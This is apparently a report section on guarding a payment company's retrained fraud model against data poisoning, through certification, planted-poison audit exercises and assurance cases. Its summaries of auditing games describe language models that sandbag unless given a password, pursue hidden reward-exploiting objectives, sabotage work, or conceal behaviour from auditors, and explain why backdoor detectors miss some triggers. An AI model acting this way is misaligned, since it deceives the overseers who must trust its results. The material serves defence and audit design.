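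In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extend partition voting to language models. They divided 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a small language model on each. The models then voted on which tool to use for a request. For the median request, the result was certified to stay the same with up to 249 changed examples, almost the maximum of 250, so this vote would typically cover an attack of 200 insertions. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

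Only 100 examples were enough to train each copy because every copy started from a pretrained language model. The certificate covers the fine-tuning data but not the data used to train the original model, and a backdoor in that model could appear in all 500 copies. The vote took 150 seconds per answer on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single copy. Running the copies in parallel would remove most of the delay but would need far more hardware.

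In a separate test against a practical attack, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data used to train models on human preferences. A vote of 20 models reduced the attack's success rate in every case they tried. In the most severe case, the rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7%.

Certified training aims to give a guarantee for a single model without dividing the data. It computes the weights the model could have ended up with under any attack of a given size. If all of them give the same answer to an input, no such attack can change that answer. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) presents a framework of this kind that also covers data removal and privacy. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* aims for an exact result for standard training, where other methods may give an overly cautious limit.

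Neither approach is ready for the payment company's weekly retraining. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that an earlier exact method was practical only with a few hundred training examples. They also report that bounds on a model's weights can become too loose to be useful after a few training steps, especially with more than two classes, and that the method they examined had been tried only on small networks.

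### Certificates for individual inputs

Each of these certificates applies to a single input. A median certificate of 9 describes a particular set of test images, and a new image could have a certificate of zero. The payment company could calculate certificates for its 20,000 held-out transactions, but it would learn nothing about a triggered payment outside that set. A certificate for an ordinary payment does not apply to the same payment with the trigger added.

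The certificate can cover a triggered input if the company evaluates that exact input. Wang and Feizi point out that this protects against a backdoor only if the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. If the trigger would fool that model, the attacker does not need to poison the data. Ghitu and Wicker still list triggered backdoors among the open problems for language models.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, calculate a joint limit on both parts of such an attack, the changes to the training data and the changes to the input. Their framework trains models on random samples of the data and adds random noise to features, labels and test inputs. The attacker's budget can include how far each value moves. Limits on distance suit small changes to an image better than changes to a payment's merchant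 code, where the next number can mean a completely different kind of shop.

The company could calculate a certificate for each live payment as it arrives, since this only requires counting the votes. A narrow gap would be a good reason to send the payment to an investigator, but a wide gap does not show that the answer is unaffected by poisoning. Suppose the attacker's 200 transactions are spread over the 50 parts and 40 of the models learn the backdoor. A triggered payment from a stolen card then gets 40 votes for approval and 10 against, and its certificate is 15 if ties favour approval. This means that no set of 15 changes to the training data could reverse the approval, although removing all 200 of the attacker's transactions could.

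## Testing the gate with deliberately planted poison

Suppose the payment company screens its weekly batch, retrains without each bank in turn, and finds nothing suspicious. The batch may contain no poison, or the checks may be unable to find poison in payment records. If the checks would miss every attack, a clean result is just as likely with an attack as without one, so the approver learns nothing from it. Published detection rates can't show whether the checks work on payment records, because most come from image collections.

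The company can test whether its checks find poison by planting poisoned data in an isolated copy of the pipeline. Because it knows which candidates it poisoned, it can calculate detection and false-alarm rates for its own data.

### Running the exercise

The exercise needs a planting team to prepare the candidates, reviewers who normally run the gate, and a referee who holds the answers and enforces the rules. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used this arrangement to test whether auditors could identify language models that deliberately did badly on tests. They began with an easier trial round, partly to look for leaks of information between the teams. The payment company could proceed as follows:

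1. The planting team chooses attack classes from the company's threat model, such as a backdoor with a rare trigger, an attack on one shop's payments, poison spread over several banks, and poison added slowly over many weeks.
2. It copies the pipeline and some past batches into an isolated environment that cannot write to production systems. There it trains some candidates on poisoned data and others on clean data.
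3. It confirms that each planted attack works. If a candidate never learned the backdoor, a check that passes it has not missed anything in the model.
4. The referee gives every candidate a neutral code. The reviewers then run the usual gate without knowing which candidates are poisoned, or how many.
5. Every stage tests every candidate, even one that an earlier stage has rejected, and the referee records each result.
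6. Once the results are final, the referee reveals the answers. The planting team destroys the poisoned models and data, and the referee checks that none of them reached production.

The clean candidates have to go through the same process as the poisoned ones. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) gave auditors pairs of similar models, one of which had an unwanted behaviour. In one round with language models, only the altered model contained extra components left over from fine-tuning, so the auditors could tell the two apart immediately. They never worked out what the unwanted behaviour was.

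Small hints can also inflate the results. In a round with backdoored image classifiers, the best method picked the right model from a pair 82% of the time, and every time when the auditors focused on the class the attacker had targeted. The payment company's reviewers should therefore not know which shops or banks the planting team has chosen. They also shouldn't compare two copies of the same week's batch, because records that appear in only one copy would be the planted ones.

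A poisoned model must never decide real payments, so the company can replay recorded requests in place of the canary. These requests should not contain the trigger, because a real attacker would withhold it at this stage.

Suppose the company tests 30 poisoned and 30 clean candidates and gets these invented results. A candidate counts as flagged if the stage would have stopped its promotion.

| Stage | Poisoned candidates flagged | Clean candidates flagged |
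|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | 2 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Regression suite | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Data screening and review | 23 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Leaving out one source | 9 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Replayed shadow and canary traffic | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| At least one stage | 27 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

The held-out test flagged two poisoned candidates and two clean ones, so it probably caught the poisoned ones by luck. Screening provided most of the protection, so an approver who later saw a promotion record without a screening result would know how much protection was missing. The referee should also record the reviewers' reasons, because a reviewer may reject a poisoned candidate for an unrelated fault without finding the poison.

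Human review is likely to be the largest cost. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, reading the flagged records takes about 180 hours per batch, so 60 candidates would take about 11,000 hours. The company could run the automatic checks on all 60 but have people review only 10 poisoned and 10 clean candidates, chosen at random. This would cut the work to about 3,700 hours but give a less precise estimate of the detection rate for the stages that depend on people.

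### What 30 planted cases can show

A detection rate measured on 30 cases can be high by luck. The usual way to allow for this is a one-sided 95% lower bound, which is the true detection rate at which a result at least this good would occur only 5% of the time. If the true rate is d, the chance of finding all n planted cases is dⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

If the gate finds all 30 planted cases, the lower bound on its detection rate is 90.5%. If it finds only 27, the bound drops to about 76%, which is the detection rate at which the chance of finding at least 27 cases is 5%.

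| Planted cases | Cases found | Lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 30 | 90% |
| 30 | 29 | 85% |
| 30 | 27 | 76% |
| 59 | 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 299 | 99% |

These bounds hold only for the kinds of attack the company planted, in the proportions it planted them. Suppose the 30 cases include six from each of five attack classes, and all three misses are in one class. The overall bound is still 76%, but the bound for that class is only 15%. Even if the gate finds all six cases in a class, the bound for that class is just 61%. A promotion record should therefore give the results for each class as well as the total.

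The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If the planting team trained 30 candidates on the same poisoned records with different random seeds, it would mostly be testing one attack 30 times. The team should vary the week, the accounts, the trigger and the target between cases.

The false-alarm rate on clean candidates needs an upper bound, calculated in the same way. Four false alarms in 30 is a rate of 13%, but the true rate could be as high as 28%. With weekly retraining, the gate would stop between seven and 15 clean candidates a year at those rates. Even with no false alarms in 30, the true rate could be as high as about 10%, or five candidates a year.

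### Backdoors that are stronger or weaker than usual

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, showed how much a detection rate can depend on the choice of test cases. They studied three detectors that examine a finished model rather than its training data. Two search for a piece of text that makes the model give the same answer to almost any input. The third is a classifier trained on the weights of 100 other models, half of them backdoored. On models from the TrojAI backdoor-detection competition, the three found between 69% and 81% of the backdoors.

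The researchers then planted their own backdoors in a small language model, RoBERTa, using two datasets and three types of trigger, and tested three detectors on them, which gave 18 comparisons. They trained a usual version of each backdoor, a weaker version with less poison and gentler training, and a stronger version with much longer training. The weaker backdoors were harder to detect than the usual ones in 12 of the 18 comparisons, and the stronger ones were also harder to detect in 12. In the most extreme case, the weight-based detector's success rate on a hate-speech dataset fell from 100% to 0%. Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 95% throughout.

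A weak backdoor is harder to find because, even if the search comes across the trigger, the model's response may be too weak for the detector to recognise. A strong backdoor can be so specific that only the exact trigger works, so similar text gives the search no sign that it is close. Longer training also moved the model's weights far from those the weight-based detector had learned from.

The company should therefore plant poison in several amounts, including the smallest that still produces a working attack. A tester who uses a large amount to make sure the backdoor works may create cases that are unusually easy or hard to find, depending on the check.

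In the experiments, the attacker controlled the training settings as well as the data. The payment company's attacker controls only the data, but the company's own settings also affect how strongly the model learns the backdoor. If an engineer doubles the length of training, a detector could stop working even though the attack hasn't changed. The study covers one small model and two datasets, so the size of the effect in a fraud classifier is unknown.

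### Blind audits of language models

Several groups have run blind exercises, often called auditing games, on language models with planted behaviours. Most of these behaviours have no secret trigger, so the success rates don't apply to a poisoned fraud classifier. The games are more useful as evidence about access, false alarms and the limits of human review.

In a 2025 game at Anthropic, three of four teams discovered a language model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how it was scored (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) points out that false alarms were not a concern in the game, because the model always had something wrong with it. The person approving a candidate model, by contrast, doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

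Taylor and colleagues included benign models to test this. Their final round had three, along with two sandbaggers, which did badly on some tests unless the input contained a password. Two of the benign models had odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. After 160 person-hours of questioning the models, reading their output and examining their internal activity, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly. They suspected all three benign models, and the only model they were confident should be deployed was a sandbagger.

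The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They caught that sandbagger when training it on a single correct answer sharply raised its score, and they cleared one of the benign models. But they became less sure about the other sandbagger, which they had flagged earlier, so they finished with two correct out of five. Later analysis suggested that the same training method would have caught this second sandbagger if they had had time to try it on the right test. Taylor and colleagues say their sample is too small for statistical guarantees, but the result is a clear warning against judging a model by whether its behaviour looks suspicious.

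The test by Egler and colleagues most closely resembles the promotion decision. Their auditor, an AI agent, can inspect the new training data and question both the original and the fine-tuned model. They tested it on eight harmful fine-tuned models and five benign ones, auditing each 20 times. The table gives the agent's detection rate with false alarms limited to 1% of the benign audits.

| What the auditor could do | Detection rate |
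|---|---|
| Question both models | 1.4% |
| Read examples from the training data | 23.1% |
| Both of these | 20.3% |
| Both, plus run a safety test adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus get summaries of the whole dataset and run code | 56.2% |

Questioning the models was almost useless on its own, because many of the attacks worked only on inputs of a particular form. The training data gave the auditor clues to that form, so it could try matching inputs on the model. The company's reviewers should also have access to the training batch and the candidate model.

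The 56.2% detection rate is less certain than one would expect from 260 audits, because there were only eight attacks. Auditing the same model 20 times measures how consistent the auditor is. The rate also depends on the false-alarm limit, which allowed one benign audit in 100 to exceed the threshold. Allowing none would have reduced the detection rate to 6.2%.

A person reading individual transcripts can sometimes find evidence that an automatic summary loses. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested Anthropic's own audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two benign ones (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). A researcher working with an automated agent correctly identified all five within two hours. The agent's report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other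 two in individual transcripts, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid it. The researcher found this evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

This was an easy test, since the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did. Three successes out of three are also consistent with a detection rate as low as 37%. Narrower behaviours may be much harder to find. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes an experiment in which auditors who could only question the models failed to tell those with a narrow planted loyalty from ordinary ones.

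### Attackers who differ from the planted cases

A real attacker may use a method the planting team never considered. The planted cases are not a random sample of real attacks, so detecting even 299 out of 299 would not give a detection rate for real ones. The game run by Taylor and colleagues shows how much detection can vary with the attack. In the trial round, the planting team made only a token effort to evade detection, and the auditors' methods mostly worked. Similar methods failed in the final round against models designed to defeat them.

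The objection matters less when the gate misses a planted attack than when it catches one. If a real attacker could carry out the missed attack, the company has found a weakness it needs to fix, whatever other attacks exist. To find more of these weaknesses, the planting team should vary the type and strength of the poison and know how the checks work, so it can try to evade them.

The company can also keep some attack classes hidden from the people who tune the checks. If the gate finds 95% of the familiar classes and 50% of the hidden ones, the 50% is the better estimate of how it would perform against an unfamiliar attack, although the company's own staff still chose every class. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their auditing tools on 12 of their 56 models, all trained to conceal their behaviour by the same method. On one group of models trained that way, the most successful tool helped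 an automated auditor identify the hidden behaviour in 87% of attempts. On the hardest group, trained to conceal by a different method, no tool improved the success rate by more than about two percentage points. That method also hid the behaviours better, so unfamiliarity may explain only part of the drop.

A held-back class is useful only until the people tuning the checks learn the results. After that, they can adjust the checks to find it, just as developers can adjust a model to a reused test set. The planting team therefore needs some new classes for each exercise.

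The company should repeat the exercise after any change that could affect detection, such as a new type of model, different training settings, another data supplier or a new screening threshold. Between full exercises, the referee could slip one planted candidate a month into the ordinary review queue, blocked from promotion. The reviewers would not be expecting it, so this would measure how they work under normal conditions. If they found all 12 in a year, the lower bound on their detection rate would be 78%.

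## Writing the assurance argument and deciding

The approver has to turn test results, screening results and measured detection rates into one decision. An assurance case does this through a structured written argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated setting. Many standards for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require assurance cases about safety, called safety cases, according to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025).

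### A claim tree for the candidate

Engineers usually draw an assurance case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and evidence at the ends of the branches. The payment company's tree could look like this:

- **Main claim:** the candidate is fit to decide payments until the next promotion, within the limits stated in the approval.
  - **Claim A:** the candidate is no worse than the production model on ordinary transactions.
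    - Evidence: the held-out test, the shadow run, and a comparison with a fixed reference model.
  - **Claim B:** the candidate still handles the known cases correctly.
    - Evidence: the required answer on all 500 regression cases.
  - **Claim C:** the candidate contains no behaviour chosen by an attacker.
    - The company knows who could have contributed training data and limits how much each of them can contribute. Evidence: data-origin records and account checks.
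    - The training data contain no poison that the company's screening can find. Evidence: the screening results and the review of flagged records.
    - No bank's data change the candidate's answers in an unexplained way. Evidence: retraining without each bank.
    - These checks find most attacks of the kinds the company has tested. Evidence: detection rates from planted poison.

Claim A fits the usual way of measuring reliability. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) expresses reliability as the probability that a model misclassifies a random input, taking into account how people will use the system. An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, so this probability can be tiny in a model with a working backdoor.

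Burton (2022) argues in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that measured failure rates are typically not enough, even without an attacker. Failures are not spread evenly over the inputs, so a safety case also needs evidence about weaknesses inside the model. The four branches under claim C add evidence that a failure rate leaves out, but they don't prove the claim, because all four could be true of a candidate with a backdoor that none of the checks can find. The company can therefore defend only a weaker version of claim C, that the remaining probability of a backdoor is low enough for the way the company will use the candidate.

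### What AMLAS requires of the data

The best-known method for writing such cases about machine learning is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a template for part of the argument. Paterson and colleagues published the journal version in 2025. The *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page from the university's Centre for Assuring Autonomy lists uses in wildfire detection, emergency braking and sepsis treatment. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) includes AMLAS and an extension, AMLAS-r, among the recent methods for systems that use machine learning.

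AMLAS requires data to be relevant (similar to the inputs the model will receive), accurate (correct in values and labels), balanced (with enough examples of each class) and complete (covering the range of conditions in which the model will work). The attacker's 200 transactions could meet all four requirements, because none of them concerns who supplied the data or why. The transactions are real payments, "legitimate" is arguably the right label, and they are too few to upset the balance or leave a gap in coverage.

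For accuracy, Hawkins and colleagues suggest having several people agree on each label, having experts check a subset, or using data from diverse sources. If the payment company's experts checked 500 random transactions out of 200,000, they would have a 39% chance of seeing at least one of the attacker's. They would have only a 9% chance of seeing two or more, and a single odd payment would not reveal a pattern. Diverse sources protect against a faulty sensor and make it possible to retrain without one source, but each additional source gives an attacker another way in.

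The AMLAS guidance treats security as a safety requirement only where it affects the safety of the model's output. It also requires developers to consider wrong inputs caused by adversarial behaviour in the deployment stage, but this covers inputs to the running model, not its training data. A company that uses AMLAS should therefore write resistance to poisoning into its requirements at the second stage. Its developers then have to produce evidence of that resistance in the later stages, because AMLAS calls for at least one verification activity for every safety requirement.

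Paterson and colleagues want a model's verifiers to work independently of its developers and to collect difficult test data with "an adversarial mindset". Their examples are fog and partly hidden road signs. Planting poison applies the same idea to the training data.

### What Assurance 2.0 adds

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) present a stricter form of argument for any engineered system. They want every step to be deductive where possible, so that the main claim must be true if the claims below it are. A step that works through a list, such as a list of hazards, therefore also needs evidence that the list is complete.

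For claim C, the list would have to contain every way of poisoning the model, and nobody can show that such a list is complete. For gaps like this, Bloomfield and Rushby advise writing the missing assumption into the tree and leaving it visibly unsupported. The payment company could add the claim "there are no other kinds of attack" with no evidence under it. Later readers of the case would then see what the approver had to take on trust.

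The company can still accept the candidate. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, a case may contain remaining doubts if its writers have examined and consciously accepted them. Unknown doubts, or known ones that nobody has addressed, undermine the case.

### Records of where the data came from

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) proposes protecting datasets, training software and models with cryptographic records of their origin. The records show whether anyone has altered a file, and they can cover the test set too. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends a simpler audit record of who changed the training data, what they changed and when.

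These records are good evidence that nobody changed the data after the company collected it. They are weak evidence against the attack in the payment example, because the attacker's transactions really came from the accounts named in the records, and a valid signature shows only where a transaction came from, not why someone made it.

The company also needs origin records to leave out one bank's data, look for links between accounts, or find an attacker's other transactions after discovering the first. With these records, it can limit how many transactions it uses from any group of connected accounts. If the limit were 20 a week, an attacker would need at least 10 apparently unconnected groups to contribute 200 transactions in a single week. But one group could still contribute 240 over a 12-week training window, so the company should also limit the total for the whole window. These limits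 would discard data from some honest businesses, so the company should measure how much they lower accuracy.

### Searching for defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason why a step in the argument might be wrong. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, from rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite. All the defeaters in this table are undercutting.

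| Possible defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| The held-out labels include the attacker's own transactions. | Investigators labelled a separate random sample without relying on disputes. |
| The production model already has the same backdoor. | An older model, trained before the suspected attack, shows no unexplained disagreement with the candidate. |
| The attacker spread the poison over several banks. | Retraining without groups of banks, and a search for links between accounts at different banks, found nothing. |
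| The attack violates the screening method's assumption. | The method found planted attacks of kinds that the people tuning it had not seen. |
| The detection rates come from an older type of model or different training settings. | The company has repeated the planted-poison exercise since the last change. |
| The reviewers read only some of the flagged records. | The review log gives the number of records flagged and the number read. |
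| The promoted model is not the one the company tested. | The two files have the same cryptographic hash. |

Suppose the candidate approves a group of 200 transactions that share an odd combination of field values, but a model trained without one bank's data flags them. This would be a rebutting defeater, and a higher accuracy score would not answer it. The company would have to find an innocent explanation, such as a real shop with unusual software, or treat the candidate as poisoned.

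People who are building a case for a candidate tend to interpret the evidence in its favour. To counter this, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing a countercase, which argues for the opposite of the main claim. One employee could use the same results to argue that this week's candidate has a backdoor. A backdoored candidate would also score 98% on the held-out set, pass the regression suite and come through the canary without an alarm, so these results don't weaken the countercase. A search for shared field values that found nothing is much harder to reconcile with a backdoor, if the same search usually finds planted triggers.

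Some engineers measure confidence by counting defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation, x|y, in which y is the number of defeaters in the argument and x is the number resolved. The paper points out that the notation does not define how much each resolved defeater should increase confidence. If the company had resolved all the defeaters in the table except the one about several banks, it would have 6|7. Adding and resolving ten trivial defeaters would raise this to 16|17 without changing the candidate's risk.

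### How much a passed check lowers the probability

Bloomfield and Rushby's main test of evidence is whether it separates a claim from its opposite. One measure they discuss, by the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares how likely the evidence e would be if the claim c were true with how likely it would be if c were false:

weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

The weight is close to 1 when the evidence strongly supports the claim, 0 when the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and negative when the evidence counts against the claim. Here, c is the claim that the candidate has no backdoor, and e is a passed check.

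Suppose the company believes before any tests that 1% of its candidates are poisoned. This starting probability is called the prior. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 would be poisoned and 9,900 clean. If both kinds pass the ordinary gate equally often, 1% of those that pass are still poisoned.

Suppose screening the training data has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, counted in candidates rather than records. It passes 10 of the 100 poisoned candidates and 8,910 of the 9,900 clean ones. Of the 8,920 candidates that pass, 10 are poisoned, or about 0.11%.

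That calculation assumes that every attack is of a kind the company has tested. Suppose only half of plausible attacks are, and the screening passes models poisoned by the other half as often as it passes clean models. Then 5 of the 50 candidates poisoned with a tested kind of attack pass, as do 45 of the other 50. The poisoned share of passing candidates rises to 50 out of 8,960, or about 0.56%.

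| Passed check | Poisoned candidates that pass | Clean candidates that pass | Weight | Probability of poisoning after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | same share as clean ones | same share as poisoned ones | 0 | 1% |
| Screening, all attacks of tested kinds | 10% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.11% |
| Screening, half of attacks of tested kinds | 50% | 90% | 0.29 | 0.56% |

The detection and false-alarm rates are uncertain. In the invented exercise with planted poison, the 95% bounds for the whole gate included a detection rate as low as 76% and a false-alarm rate as high as 28%. At those values, with half of attacks untested, the probability of poisoning after a pass is 0.67%. The untested attacks therefore matter more than the small number of planted cases, so the company would gain more from planting new kinds of attack than from repeating familiar ones.

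The same arithmetic gives the chance that a flagged candidate is poisoned. If all attacks are of tested kinds, the screening flags 90 poisoned candidates and 990 clean ones, so the chance is 8.3%. A flag justifies an investigation, but most flagged candidates will be clean.

Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer ratings such as low, medium and high to numerical probabilities. The numbers are still useful for seeing which assumption the conclusion depends on most.

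### Why results from several checks cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose the candidate passes a second check with the same detection and false-alarm rates as the screening. If the two checks' errors are independent and all attacks are of tested kinds, a poisoned candidate passes both checks 1% of the time and a clean one 81% of the time. The probability that this candidate is poisoned then falls to 0.012%.

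However, checks often make the same mistakes. Two methods that look for poisoned examples in the model's internal representation will both tend to miss an attack whose examples resemble clean ones in that representation. If the second check misses exactly the attacks that the first misses and raises the same false alarms, passing it leaves the probability at 0.11%.

Even independent checks can share a gap in coverage. If both miss the same half of plausible attacks, passing both lowers the probability of poisoning only from 0.56% to 0.51%. More checks of the same kinds, however good, cannot lower it below about 0.50%, because models poisoned by the untested attacks pass as often as clean models do.

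Multiplying the stages' miss rates can also make a gate look worse than it is. In the invented exercise, this predicts that 4.6 of the 30 poisoned candidates would pass every stage, but the referee counted three. The company should use the direct count, which already includes any overlap between the stages. This is why every stage has to test every planted candidate.

When no such count exists, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest modelling how the pieces of evidence depend on one another and trying a range of values. In 2021, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* described calculating confidence as very much a research topic and said that many cases would rely on qualitative judgement.

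Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, show how to account for untested conditions when calculating a failure rate. Their example is a car's stop-sign detector, which should miss a sign without giving a warning less than 0.2% of the time. The tests cover German streets, but the car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. They estimate that 0.05% of inputs will fall outside the tested conditions and assume that the detector fails on all of them. Its failure rate in the tests then has to stay below about 0.15% instead of 0.2%.

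The payment company can make the same worst-case assumption by supposing that every untested attack passes the screening. The probability of poisoning after a pass then rises from 0.56% to 0.61%. In the driving example, the 0.05% is based on records of where vehicles have driven and how often traffic signs have changed. The payment company has no such records of attacks, so it has to rely largely on experts to estimate the share of attacks that is untested. Kläs and colleagues advise experts to be pessimistic.

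### Choosing the prior

The company has to estimate the 1% prior using judgment, because no test can measure it. The estimate should reflect how easily outsiders can contribute data, how much a successful attack would earn, and what has happened at similar companies. The company's own record of finding no attacks is weak evidence that they are rare if its checks would have missed them.

The prior probability that a candidate is poisoned is easier to judge by thinking about attacks instead of candidates. Suppose the company expects one attacker to poison one week of its data every ten years, during which it trains 520 weekly candidates. If each candidate uses only one week of data, one in 520 is poisoned, or 0.19%. If each uses the latest 12 weeks, the same poison affects 12 candidates, or 2.3%. The prior therefore depends on the training window as well as the attacker.

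The company must also avoid counting evidence twice. If it lowers the prior because its account checks keep most attackers out, it can't later treat those checks as additional evidence for the same candidate.

People will disagree about the prior, so the assurance case should show the result for several values. With half of attacks untested, passing the screening gives these probabilities:

| Prior | Probability of poisoning after a pass |
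|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 0.56% |
| 10% | 5.8% |

If the decision is the same in every row, the company doesn't need to settle the disagreement. The record should keep the assumptions next to the numbers. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which applies Assurance 2.0, cites Bloomfield and Rushby's more recent argument that no single measurement can express confidence in a case.

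### Four possible decisions

The acceptable probability of a backdoor depends on the cost of a backdoor and the cost of waiting. As an invented example, suppose a backdoor would cost the payment company €500,000 before anyone found it, and keeping the old model for another week would lose the company €10,000 to new kinds of fraud. The two costs balance at a probability of 10,000 / 500,000, or 2%. At 0.56%, the expected loss from promoting the candidate is €2,800, so promotion is cheaper. At 5.8%, it is €29,000, so waiting is cheaper.

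This comparison assumes that the old model is clean. If the suspected poison has been in the data for months, the production model may have the same backdoor, in which case keeping it in service would not avoid the risk.

| Decision | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|
| Promote | Claims A and B hold, all the planned checks ran, no serious defeater is open, and the probability is well below the balance point. |
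| Promote with limits | Claims A and B hold, but a check is missing or the probability is close to the balance point or above it. |
| Retrain without a source | The suspicion concerns one source, and the others supply enough data. |
| Reject | Claim A or B fails, or there is strong evidence of a backdoor and nobody knows where it came from. |

Limits reduce the possible loss. If they cut the cost of a backdoor from €500,000 to €100,000, the balance point rises from 2% to 10%, and the expected loss at 5.8% falls to €5,800. Under one such limit, when the candidate approves a payment that an older model would block, an investigator reviews it before the money leaves.

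If this happened to 10,000 payments in a million, reviewing them all at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours. Reviewing only the largest 2% would take about 17 hours. An attacker could stay below the size limit, but each theft would then be smaller.

Retraining from scratch without a source produces a new candidate, which has to go through the whole gate again. Leaving out one of the 10 banks removes a tenth of the data and everything the model could have learned directly from that bank's customers. The new candidate may be noticeably worse for those customers, so the company should report their results as a separate slice.

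If the company rejects a candidate model, it should keep the model and its training data for investigators and pause automatic retraining until they finish.

### Conditions for promotion

A promotion should come with conditions that limit the damage if the decision is wrong. The first is to keep an older model that the company has reason to trust. AWS recommends keeping versions of both the data and the models so that a team can return to one known to be good. If an attack began five weeks ago, last week's model could contain the same backdoor, so the company needs a version from before the attack. It also has to keep the code that prepares that model's inputs and test occasionally that the model still runs.

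The second condition is a log that lets investigators work backwards from a stolen payment. It should contain the field values, model version and score for each payment, and the source, arrival time and origin of the label for each training record. Payment companies commonly wait 120 days, or about 17 weeks, for disputes. The model that approved a disputed payment may have learned from transactions up to 12 weeks older than the payment, so the company has to keep its training records for at least 29 weeks.

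The third is monitoring aimed at the remaining risk. AMLAS requires developers to check throughout a system's operation that the assumptions in its safety case still hold, and to plan a response if they don't. The payment company could group disputed payments by unusual combinations of field values and investigate when several share one, since average accuracy is the wrong measure for detecting a backdoor. It could also keep running the older model alongside the candidate and look for such combinations among the payments the two models classify differently. Neither method prevents the first theft, but both could shorten the attack.

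The approver should also specify when the approval ends. It could lapse at the next promotion, or earlier if the company finds a connected group of suspicious accounts, loses a data source or discovers an error in the held-out labels.

### Renewing the case every week

Hawkins and colleagues require their deployment stage for the first release and every later update. A company that retrains weekly can't write a new argument each time, but it can keep the tree's structure and update the evidence. Each week it needs new test results, new screening results and a new comparison between banks. It can keep the threat model and the measured detection rates until something changes that affects them.

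*Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes software that supports this kind of reuse. It stores the claims and evidence in notebooks, which are documents that combine text with runnable code. Each piece of evidence includes the versions of the model and data it came from, and an assessor can rerun the code. This would make it easy to notice a case that still contains last month's screening result. The software does not determine whether the new evidence supports the old claim, so someone still has to read the result and write a conclusion every week.

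### Laws and standards

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) names data poisoning among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. The code is voluntary, and the government intended it to help create a global standard at ETSI, a European standards body.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. It does not set a detection rate, so a company has to justify its own. The Act's high-risk category for assessing creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the payment company's classifier would probably fall outside it, while a bank's credit-scoring model would not. The duties start on different dates for different kinds of system, so a company should check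 which date applies to its own.

*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) describes NIST's 2025 report on attacks against machine learning, AI 100-2, as an authoritative taxonomy of attacks and mitigations. The payment company could use the taxonomy to look for kinds of attack missing from its planted-poison exercise, but classifying an attack does not show that the company's checks can detect it.

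The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on planned changes to medical devices that use AI is closer to the problem of weekly retraining. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely effects. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. A payment company could use the same arrangement internally. Senior managers would approve the gate, its detection rates and its limits once, and the weekly approver would check that the candidate falls within them.
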